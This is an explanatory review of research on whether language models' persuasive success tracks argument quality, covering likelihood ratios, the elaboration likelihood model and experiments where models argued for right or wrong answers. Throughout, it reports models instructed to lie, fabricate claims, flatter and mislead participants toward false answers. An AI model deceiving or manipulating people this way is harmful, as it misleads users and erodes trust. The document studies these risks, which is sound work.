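# Whether the persuasive success of language models tracks the quality of their arguments

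## What it means for persuasion to track argument quality

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text and write replies. A few minutes' conversation with one can change what a person thinks about a policy, a factual question or a moral choice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinion further in written conversation than elite debaters did, including four world champions.

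Whether models persuade people is a separate question from whether they do so because their arguments are good. Hahn (2020) observes in *Argument quality in Real-World Argumentation* that people exchange arguments to get at the truth in science, in court and in everyday life. This works only if better arguments tend to win. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that a campaign with the most capable AI could instead beat a rival with a stronger case.

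An experiment on the American minimum wage shows why it is not obvious what it means for persuasion to track argument quality. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked people whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour, then had one of four models argue against each person's answer. In the plainer version of the models' instructions, the two sides differed only in whether the text said "support" or "oppose". All four models persuaded people in both directions. Among people who initially favoured the increase, a net 10% to 16% switched sides, depending on the model; among those who initially opposed it, a net 13% to 20% did. Across this issue and a second one, college tuition for immigrants, a model declined to argue its assigned side in only one of several thousand conversations.

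If there is a right answer about $15, one of those two groups moved away from it. Both groups may still have heard good arguments, since there may be good reasons on both sides, and a person who has mostly heard one side may be right to move toward the other. Reading the transcripts doesn't settle whether the arguments were good either. One model argued against the raise on the grounds that a flat $15 would be too high in many rural areas, citing an MIT calculator that puts a living wage for a single adult at roughly $12 to $19 an hour in cheap counties and in the mid-$20s in expensive cities. An advocate of the raise could use the same figures, since even $12 is far above $7.25.

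### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from variations on one design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement of opinion from 0 to 100, and the study then assigned participants to groups at random. Most had a conversation of two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to argue for a set position. The average conversation had seven exchanges and lasted nine minutes. Some participants instead read a static 200-word persuasive message, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who talked to the model minus the average in the control group. For example, if those averages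 are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points.

These studies need a control group because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. What the control group does between the two questions affects what the result means. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about something neutral, which removes any effect of simply chatting to a machine. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave the control group information cards that favoured one side, so their result measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Chen and colleagues used an unrelated video. Their figures for the minimum wage are also shares of people who changed sides, not points on a 0 to 100 scale.

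An average opinion shift of ten points can mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. A flawless argument and a fraudulent one can also produce the same average shift.

Researchers shape a model's behaviour in two main ways, prompting and post-training. A prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. In the minimum-wage experiment, the plain prompt only asked the model to persuade, while another told it to act as a canvasser who specialises in facts and evidence. Post-training happens earlier, when a developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further to change how it behaves, for example to make it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift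 the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted a dozen or more replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. The prediction does not measure whether a reply is true or reasonable, so this method favours good arguments only if listeners find them more persuasive, and it is uncertain whether they do.

### Four senses of quality

People who call an argument good may mean that its claims are true, that its claims give anyone who accepts them more reason to accept the conclusion, that it leaves out nothing that would change the verdict, or that its conclusion is true. The first three are features of the argument, but whether the conclusion is true depends on the world, so a good argument can still have a false conclusion.

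Suppose a cold remedy does nothing. In a trial, 100 people take it and another 100 take a dummy pill, and 70 in each group recover within a week. A seller announces that 70 of the 100 people who took the remedy recovered within a week. This is true, and it would count a little in the remedy's favour to someone who knew nothing else, but it misleads by leaving out the dummy pill results. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering.

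A sceptic might say the remedy is useless because it comes in a green box. This argument is worthless, even though the box is green and the remedy is useless. Another sceptic might invent a trial in which people on the remedy did worse, which would be a strong argument if the trial existed. If a useless remedy goes through enough trials, one will favour it by luck. A doctor who knows only of that trial and reports it in good faith argues reasonably for something false.

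Real conversations contain such mismatches. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to defend the correct answer to a reasoning question, and the participant was persuaded. Anyone who counted correct answers would score this as a success for truth, and it was one in the sense that the participant ended up with the correct answer.

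Several researchers draw a broader distinction between persuasion that works through a person's reasoning and influence that bypasses it. Akbulut and colleagues call the first rational persuasion. It supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents the facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This distinction is sensible, but ratings taken before and after a conversation cannot show which kind of influence changed someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy, because it counts changes of mind by either route. In one of their conditions, the model had a covert goal but was told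 not to invent misinformation or deceive. It still argued for only one side, so even a model that fully followed those instructions could leave out anything that weakened its case.

Perceived argument strength is a listener's own rating of how strong an argument was. It measures the argument's effect on the listener, so it cannot substitute for a measure of quality. A fluent speaker may get high ratings for a poor argument. Using these ratings to measure quality also risks circularity, since people may call an argument convincing just because it convinced them.

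People's opinions of an adviser also may not match how readily they follow its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but took the AI's advice just as readily. It is therefore useful that Jones and colleagues recorded whether participants adopted the adviser's conclusions separately from their final ratings of how persuasive, likeable and reliable it had been and how often it had been wrong. Scores for style don't measure argument quality either. Chen and colleagues had a model rate conversations for ten persuasive strategies, including the use of named sources and numbers. A conversation can score highly for using numbers even if those numbers are wrong or irrelevant.

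### Tracking as a likelihood ratio

Persuasion tracks argument quality when good cases persuade more often than bad ones. If a good case has probability *g* of persuading the listener and a bad case has probability *b*, the likelihood ratio is *g*/*b*. When the ratio is above 1, success is some evidence that the case is good. When it is 1, success is no evidence either way. When it is below 1, bad cases persuade more often, so a listener who notices that she has changed her mind has some reason to suspect that the case was bad.

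How far she may go in either direction depends also on how common good cases were to begin with. Call that share *p*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a case is good, given that it persuaded:

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are good and persuade, and the denominator is the share of all cases that persuade, whether good or bad.

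Suppose there are 200 cases, half of them good, and that good cases persuade 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. Then 60 good cases and 40 bad ones succeed, so a listener who has changed her mind has a 60% chance of having heard a good case, up from 50% before she listened. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If bad cases also persuade 60% of the time, 60 of the 120 successful cases are good and the chance is only 50%, though her change of mind may feel the same in both situations.

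Persuasive power and tracking are therefore separate. Suppose a new model's success rate rises from 60% to 90% with good cases and from 40% to 60% with bad ones. It now wins 75% of its conversations instead of 50%, but the ratio is still 1.5. High persuasive power also limits tracking. No case can persuade more than 100% of the time, so a model that wins 80% of the time with bad cases cannot have a ratio above 1.25.

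The starting share of good cases matters as much as the ratio. If only one case in five is good, and good cases persuade 1.5 times as often as bad ones, a persuaded listener has a 27% chance of having heard a good case. That is better than 20%, but she has still probably heard a bad one. Experimenters set the starting share, but outside the laboratory it depends on who uses the models and for what.

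When "good" means that the conclusion is true, researchers often report the truth advantage, *g* minus *b*, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true conclusion than for a false one. The truth advantage can stay the same while the ratio of *g* to *b* changes. Success rates of 60% and 40% differ by 20 percentage points, as do rates of 30% and 10%, but the first pair has a ratio of 1.5 and the second has a ratio of 3.

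### What each kind of experiment can estimate

To estimate *g* and *b* separately, a researcher must sort cases into good and bad without relying on whether they worked. The standard political experiment does not do this, so it gives only an overall success rate, which many different pairs of values would fit. If half the cases are good, an overall rate of 50% could mean that good and bad cases each persuade half the time, or that good ones persuade 75% of the time and bad ones 25%. Setting the models against champion debaters shows who changes people's views more, but it does not determine *g* and *b* either.

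When questions have known answers, arguments can be sorted by whether their conclusions are true. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts, and assigned a model to argue for either the right or the wrong option. The success rates for the right and wrong options are *g* and *b* respectively, so "good" here means that the conclusion is true. The study did not control the quality of the reasoning in the same way. The prompt allowed the model to give false information on either side, so it could defend a right answer badly.

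Other experimenters vary the reasons, as when Landes and colleagues had a model support its moral recommendations with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Comparing these conditions helps show whether support for the conclusion makes a difference. It also helps detect deference, which is accepting a conclusion because of its source rather than the reasons given. If people change their views just as much when the adviser gives no reasons, the adviser's reasons probably weren't what persuaded them. This inference can fail, because a recommendation without reasons can prompt people to think of their own.

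Fact-checking suits collections of conversations too large for anyone to read. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search score 466,769 claims for accuracy, and compared a sample of its scores with those of professional fact-checkers. The method measures the truth of claims and claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. It would rate all of the cold remedy seller's claims as accurate. Conversations with more false claims may also differ in other ways, such as being longer or denser. To separate the effect of false claims from these differences, the researchers also explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model under ordinary instructions.

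When a question has no known correct answer, researchers may have to judge persuasion by some other standard. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in groups and give their opinions before and after. Study participants discussed the same policy proposals with one of six models, and the researchers compared the resulting shifts in opinion with those in the polls. A match counts in a model's favour only if one already believes that deliberation improves opinions.

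Moral questions are the least likely to have an agreed answer. Landes and colleagues point out that most work on AI persuasion has dealt with matters where there is often a "right" answer, unlike whether to offer one's partner the last slice of pizza. Policy questions mix facts and values. Whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment is a disputed factual question, but how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay depends on values. On such questions of value, experimenters can still vary the reasons in an argument and check its facts, but they can't count how often people moved toward the right answer, because there is no agreed one.

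## What research on human audiences led people to expect

Psychologists were studying whether good arguments are more persuasive long before language models could write them. By the 1970s their results were hard to reconcile. Crediting a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and made it less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that what persuades people depends on how closely they pay attention.

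### Attention, arguments and cues

Petty and Cacioppo call careful thought about information that bears on an issue "elaboration." In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the proposal. Another supports the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he is against any tax increase. Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion through careful thought the central route and persuasion through shortcuts the peripheral route. On the peripheral route, people respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Landes and colleagues drew on this distinction when they separated deferring to an AI's moral advice from weighing its reasons. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so someone who cares a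 great deal about an issue but can't follow the arguments may still have to rely on cues.

The theory predicts that as people pay closer attention, argument strength matters more and cues matter less. It also predicts that changes of mind produced by close attention last longer, guide behaviour more and hold up better against counter-arguments. If someone still holds an opinion months after the conversation that produced it, that is some evidence that she thought about the arguments, but much weaker evidence that the arguments were good. Petty and Cacioppo compare the careful listener to a student who has studied hard for an exam and works through every question. The student is more likely to be right than a classmate who guesses from the position of the answers, but her reasoning may still be illogical and her answers wrong.

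Many experiments on the theory used the same proposal, that American students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments, the expertise of their source and the personal relevance of the issue. The quality of the arguments was the main influence on people's attitudes when the issue was highly relevant to them, and the source's expertise was the main influence when it was not.

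In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo studied how the number of arguments in a message affects persuasion. According to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985), readers who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Strong cases may tend to be longer than weak ones, so people could learn to treat length as a sign of strength. Among readers with a stake in the issue, the effect of adding arguments depended on the quality of those arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a further test in which students voted on the questions for their own final exam, to make sure that they cared. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither involvement nor the number of arguments (nine or three) had a significant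 effect on its own.

A longer list of arguments can also backfire. In four experiments on political and health topics, Obermaier and Koch found in *The paradox of argument strength* that weak arguments can undermine strong ones presented with them. These findings matter for language models because they can fit many factual claims into a short conversation. An inattentive listener may agree because there are many claims, without judging them as a careful listener would.

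### How much argument strength matters

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, broadly support the elaboration likelihood model. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) found that strong arguments persuaded people more when the issue affected outcomes they cared about. Weak arguments persuaded them less, though less consistently. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

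Argument strength has a modest average effect on persuasion. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 13 effect sizes from Carpenter's data, covering 1,684 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.19 between the strength of a message's arguments and its persuasiveness. Suppose that half of a large audience hears strong arguments and half hears weak ones, that attitudes in each half follow a bell curve, and that anyone who ends up above the overall average counts as persuaded. With that correlation, strong arguments would persuade about 58% of their listeners and weak ones about 42%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4.

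This is a fairly large effect by the standards of persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and found a median correlation of about 0.10. But the effect of argument strength is not dependable. Its prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a similar new study would plausibly fall, ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so such a study could find weaker arguments more persuasive.

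Giving more evidence instead of less had a somewhat larger average effect of 0.225, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40. People who respond to the amount of evidence may be reasoning well, since more evidence is often more reason to believe something, or they may be counting claims without judging them. We can't tell which from the average.

Good practice in argument does not seem to make messages much less persuasive. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) cites a review of 17 studies in which openly stating the conclusion made messages slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken found small average advantages for naming the source of information (0.07) and for making arguments explicit (0.14), although the prediction intervals for both included zero.

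### The circularity objection

The meaning of the results on argument strength depends on how researchers decided which arguments were strong. Petty and Cacioppo tested arguments on readers. They classed a message as strong if readers who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and as weak if those thoughts were mostly unfavourable.

O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this makes the theory's main prediction true by definition. If strong arguments are defined as the ones attentive readers like, then attentive readers are bound to like them. Presenting this as a discovery, he wrote, is like saying "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If an experiment came out the other way, researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments or had failed to make people pay attention. So the experiments alone cannot show that people detect quality.

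The arguments that test readers preferred might still have been better arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) checked this with Schellens and Verhoeven's method, which provides critical questions for each type of argument. For an argument that explains why something happened, one question is whether another explanation is plausible. Two judges applied the questions to 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the comprehensive exam. Their answers were 90% favourable and 3% unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. The test readers' preferences therefore agreed with an independent standard, at least for this set of arguments.

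That doesn't settle what the readers were responding to. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, pointed out that these arguments differed in two ways: how likely the proposal was to have the claimed effect, and how desirable that effect would be. Higher starting salaries are attractive whether or not an exam would lead to them. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the arguments, the ratings of the strong and weak ones differed only in desirability. The two judges later found differences in likelihood too, which suggests that ordinary readers had missed them.

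The 2002 study followed this up with an experiment on 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. All of them read that a new oral exam would bring the same three benefits, but half read a version with flawed support. That version reported that average grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, then added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. It relied on a teacher's word that the exam had made teachers better. Its evidence that university graduates would earn more came from a hotel and catering school.

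The flaws made no significant difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who read that the exam was coming to their own university the following year. With only 30 people reading each version, the study had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, so it can't rule out an effect of the usual size. The thoughts the students listed about the message are more informative, because only two of the 302 mentioned the flaws.

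Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, separately varied the likelihood and the desirability of the effects that texts promised, and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. Responding to desirability is reasonable, because a policy's benefits are a reason to support it. But this gives readers little protection against a persuader who can invent the benefits.

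### Bayesian argument strength

The main alternative standard comes from the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. They measure an argument by how far it should change a reasonable person's belief, regardless of whether it persuades anyone. The calculation again uses Bayes' theorem, but here the likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

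Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that the oral exam improves grades. She then learns that grades rose at a university that adopted it. She judges that such a rise had an 80% chance if the exam works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her confidence should rise to 80%. Then she reads about the tutorials and realizes that grades might well have risen without the exam, so she changes the two chances to 90% and 60%. The ratio falls to 1.5, and her confidence should be only 60%. A reader who starts from the same assumptions and is still 80% confident after reading about the tutorials has overestimated the argument by 20 percentage points.

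The calculation also depends on how reliable the source is. If an adviser would report a rise in grades whether or not the exam worked, the ratio is 1, and a student who knows this should stay at 50%. But if she believes the adviser is honest, it is reasonable for her to move to 80%. Invented evidence can therefore mislead people who reason correctly from what they believe.

This standard avoids the circularity, but it requires probabilities, and people with different background knowledge may reasonably assign different ones. The same argument can therefore be strong for one listener and weak for another without either making a mistake.

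This account also treats a speaker's expertise as part of the evidence, whereas Petty and Cacioppo usually treat it as a shortcut. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) had already argued that persuasion has only one route, and that people reason from an expert's endorsement the same way they reason from a table of data. Early experiments paired long, difficult arguments with short, easy cues, so inattentive readers may have used the evidence that took the least effort.

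Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, asked participants how strongly a fictional character would believe a claim after receiving evidence for it. They varied how carefully the character was thinking, how good the argument was and how reliable its source was. They found that argument quality and source reliability both mattered, and that the character's level of thought did not change the effect of either. This favours the Bayesian account over the Elaboration Likelihood Model, but the study tested how people expect others to reason, and the participants might have behaved differently when inattentive themselves.

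### Whether listeners are gullible

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a more hopeful view of listeners. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. Speakers tend to look for reasons that support their own side and settle for weak ones, because they can improve them if someone objects. Listeners are more demanding, because a bad argument could mislead them. People should therefore be better at judging arguments than at producing them.

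In a 2016 study by Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, people argued for their answers to reasoning problems and later evaluated some of those same arguments, presented as someone else's. Among those who didn't notice that the arguments were their own, more than half rejected them, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer was wrong.

Sperber, Mercier and their colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the checks that listeners apply to what others tell them. Listeners consider whether a claim fits what they already know and whether the speaker is competent and honest. Without such checks, dishonest speakers would exploit their listeners, who would then do better not to listen at all. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people's preference for strong arguments may partly explain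 why mass persuasion is so difficult. Earlier research on human advisers, which Jones and colleagues review, also offers some evidence of vigilance. People relied more on advisers who had been accurate before. In some experiments they could recognise a poor adviser without learning the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

Vigilance is less useful against facts that a listener cannot check. In a reasoning problem, she has all the information she needs, so she can see from a good argument that an answer is right. If she hears a statistic about employment, she may notice that it doesn't support the conclusion or that it contradicts something she knows, but in a conversation of a few minutes she usually can't find out whether it is real. The Nijmegen students overlooked flaws that were visible in the text, and a well-chosen made-up fact may have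 no visible flaws.

The risk of being caught discourages some lying between people, since someone who makes things up may later lose a friend's trust. Participants in AI persuasion experiments have often never used the system before, so they have had no chance to learn how reliable it is.

### Two predictions for language models

These theories lead to different predictions about what happens when a language model argues for something false. Even the elaboration likelihood model alone can support more than one prediction. Jones and colleagues used it to predict that people would examine each claim more closely if an adviser had a poor record, which should increase the truth advantage. But they also reasoned that people who learned that an adviser was always wrong might treat that record as a cue and stop examining its arguments.

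Costello and colleagues describe a broader disagreement, in which one view is that listeners recognise strong arguments. If so, models should be more persuasive when they argue for true conclusions, because the evidence for these is more plentiful and more compelling. Models can produce arguments very easily, so their persuasiveness would depend on how good the available arguments are. If people can spot a model's inventions, this advantage could survive even when the model is allowed to lie, and the likelihood ratio would then be above 1.

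The rival prediction is that claims only have to look like facts to persuade. A model could then supply as many convincing claims for a false conclusion as for a true one, and the ratio would be close to 1. It could even fall below 1, because a model arguing for a falsehood can choose whatever claims are most convincing, while one that keeps to the truth is limited to existing evidence.

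## A single AI adviser arguing for right and wrong answers

Jones and colleagues tested these rival predictions with questions that have known answers but that people often get wrong. One question is whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The level goes down, but only 19% of the 90 students who tried out the questions chose that answer. Across all 30 questions, the students scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

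In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered every question and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Each then discussed five of the questions by text with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The prompt instructed the model to persuade the participant of an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. The participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

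The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It defended the right answer every time for some participants, half the time for others and never for the rest. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. These four questions were the ones the participant had answered most confidently, two rightly and two wrongly. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question the participant had been unsure about (average confidence was 21%) and had the adviser argue against her answer. The adviser was therefore right with about half of the participants.

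### Listeners who were unsure

In the fifth conversation, the adviser succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for wrong answers and 76% when arguing for right ones. This gap could easily arise by chance. The researchers estimated that 40% of these people would have switched without any argument.

The two success rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.82, or 0.93. Half of the adviser's answers were right, so a participant who switched had a 48% chance of having moved to the right answer (0.76/(0.76 + 0.82)). This estimate is rough because there were only about 60 people on each side. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.77 to 1.12, which corresponds to a 44% to 53% chance of being right. These results are compatible with a slight advantage for either side, but not with a ratio as high as 1.5.

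A participant in this position had no reason to be more confident in her answer after switching than before the conversation. But average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### When right answers had an advantage

The results were different in the first conversation of each session, when the adviser had no track record and the participant was usually confident about the question. In the first experiment, when the adviser disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time with right answers and 61% of the time with wrong ones, though this gap could have been due to chance. A second experiment with 128 new participants produced a larger gap, 88% against 54%. Across the first conversations of all four experiments, the figures were 82% and 60%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At these rates, if half of the adviser's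 answers are right, a listener who switches has a 58% chance of having moved to the right one.

The participants' confidence seems to explain why the first and fifth conversations differed. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no indication of whether it was right this time. The adviser persuaded participants 81% of the time when its answer was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. Using a statistical model, they estimated that this gap was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

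Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident and right. Among people who started with the right answer, the adviser's estimated success rate fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among those who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Perhaps people who were sure of a right answer often had a good reason for it, which they could weigh against the adviser's argument.

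A confident person can't tell which of these two groups she is in. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. So if an adviser that picks its side at random disagrees with such a person, there is a 45% chance that the adviser is right. Given the success rates of 77% and 60%, that chance is still only 51% if she then switches to the adviser's answer.

The advantage of right answers also depended on conversation. In a third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without reasons. On the first four questions, among participants who never saw the correct answers, conversations succeeded 81% of the time for right answers and 48% for wrong ones, while hints succeeded 25% of the time for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. So right answers did better in conversation either because the arguments for them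 were better or because talking gave participants a chance to find the flaws in the arguments for wrong ones, rather than simply because right answers sounded more plausible once mentioned.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage on a subject where many people have strong views. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o sources to cite and had it argue for or against a factual claim about COVID-19. When it disagreed with the participant, it succeeded in 75% of the 83 sessions in which it was right and 51% of the 140 in which it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.5.

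Although right answers were more persuasive, the participants did not become more accurate overall. They judged 61% of the claims correctly before the conversations and 60% afterwards. Because they usually started out right, an adviser that disagreed with them was usually wrong. Disagreeing advisers corrected about 62 wrong answers but talked people out of about 71 right ones, so a participant who gave in to one had only a 47% chance of ending up with the right answer.

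### Human persuaders

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants as persuaders, using American adults recruited online. Jones and colleagues assigned sides to the human persuaders at random too, so about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. On the final question, where participants were about 90% confident in their answers, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a ratio of 1.2, and its advantage for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

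This suggests that correct answers have a larger advantage when people argue with each other than when they argue with a model. The experiment could not establish that, however, because the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant.

The gap may be larger for humans because people find it hard to defend what they don't believe. When human persuaders argued for a wrong answer after originally choosing the right one, they succeeded only 26% of the time. But they did best of all, at 74%, when they argued for a right answer after originally choosing a wrong one, so arguing against their first opinion was not a handicap in itself. Perhaps some of these persuaders worked out why the assigned answer was right and could then explain it to someone who had made the same mistake.

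GPT-5's results have a further ambiguity, because the right answer is usually also the one the model would give if asked directly. It may argue better for whatever its training has inclined it to say, in which case the advantage of right answers would disappear on subjects where the training is wrong.

### Track record and feedback

People could make up for a low likelihood ratio by learning which advisers to trust. Participants learned this when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the first experiment, an adviser that had been right all four times succeeded in 95% of the final conversations, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong every time.

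The second experiment was the same except that participants never saw the correct answers. The adviser with the perfect record succeeded 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 89% of the time.

Those participants had been unsure of their answers to the final question. In the third experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. With feedback, the adviser with the good record still talked 67% of people out of the right answer, compared with 21% for the one that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

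Relying more on an adviser with a good record is sensible, but it is a form of deference, and it makes people easier to mislead when the adviser is wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded people of wrong answers 96% of the time, though only 24 people were in that position. The one-line hints in the third experiment were also more persuasive after a good record. When people received feedback, the hints changed 25% of answers if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. The hints contained no reasons, so this difference can't have come from better arguments.

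The conversations in that experiment had an effect beyond deference. Persuasion on the final question succeeded 42% of the time overall with conversations, compared with 17% with hints. The entire difference came from cases where the AI argued for wrong answers.

Participants were more aware of differences in the advisers' reliability than their choices suggest. In the second experiment, they received no feedback but still estimated that the adviser with the good record had made fewer mistakes than the others, yet they followed all three equally often. In the first, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it 61% of the time. They also could not tell whether it was making honest errors or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

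Participants had high trust in the model from the beginning. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, compared with 50% for human persuaders. Feedback lowered trust in unreliable advisers more than it raised trust in good ones. Outside the laboratory, such feedback may be slow or never come. Someone who takes a model's advice on diet or a career may not find out for years whether it was good, and even then other causes will have affected the outcome.

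### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues had another model label the persuaders' tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human coders on a sample. Flattery was the most consistent predictor of success. When the adviser complimented the participant's reasoning in its opening message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, controlling for how the participant had begun the conversation. Misleading statements also predicted success, although the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

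These are correlations, and a model may flatter people who already seem receptive. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. If flattery does cause some of the persuasion, that part doesn't depend on the quality of the argument, because a compliment isn't evidence for an answer.

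Need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, predicted resistance better than any other participant trait. A participant one standard deviation above the average was about 4 percentage points less likely to switch. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant in those subjects, although their original answers were slightly more accurate.

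The finding on need for cognition fits the elaboration likelihood model, but it doesn't show that thoughtful people are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Both kinds may persuade them less often, by the same proportion, which would leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

### Quizzes with money at stake

The participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, nor did the human persuaders for winning. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered bonuses for both in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main study, 888 Americans took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

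For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer or the wrong one. Some questions were general knowledge, and others paired the right answer with an invented alternative, such as the Incas and the "Shiamesh". The rest asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A follow-up study tested DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories.

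| Persuader | Agreement when steering toward the right answer | Agreement when steering toward the wrong answer | Quiz accuracy when steered right | Quiz accuracy when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2% in the main study and 75.3% in the follow-up. DeepSeek's agreement figures leave out the finance and conspiracy questions. On the remaining question types, the paid humans from the main study got people to agree with right answers 89.8% of the time and with wrong ones 28.2% of the time, so DeepSeek clearly outperformed them only at misleading people.

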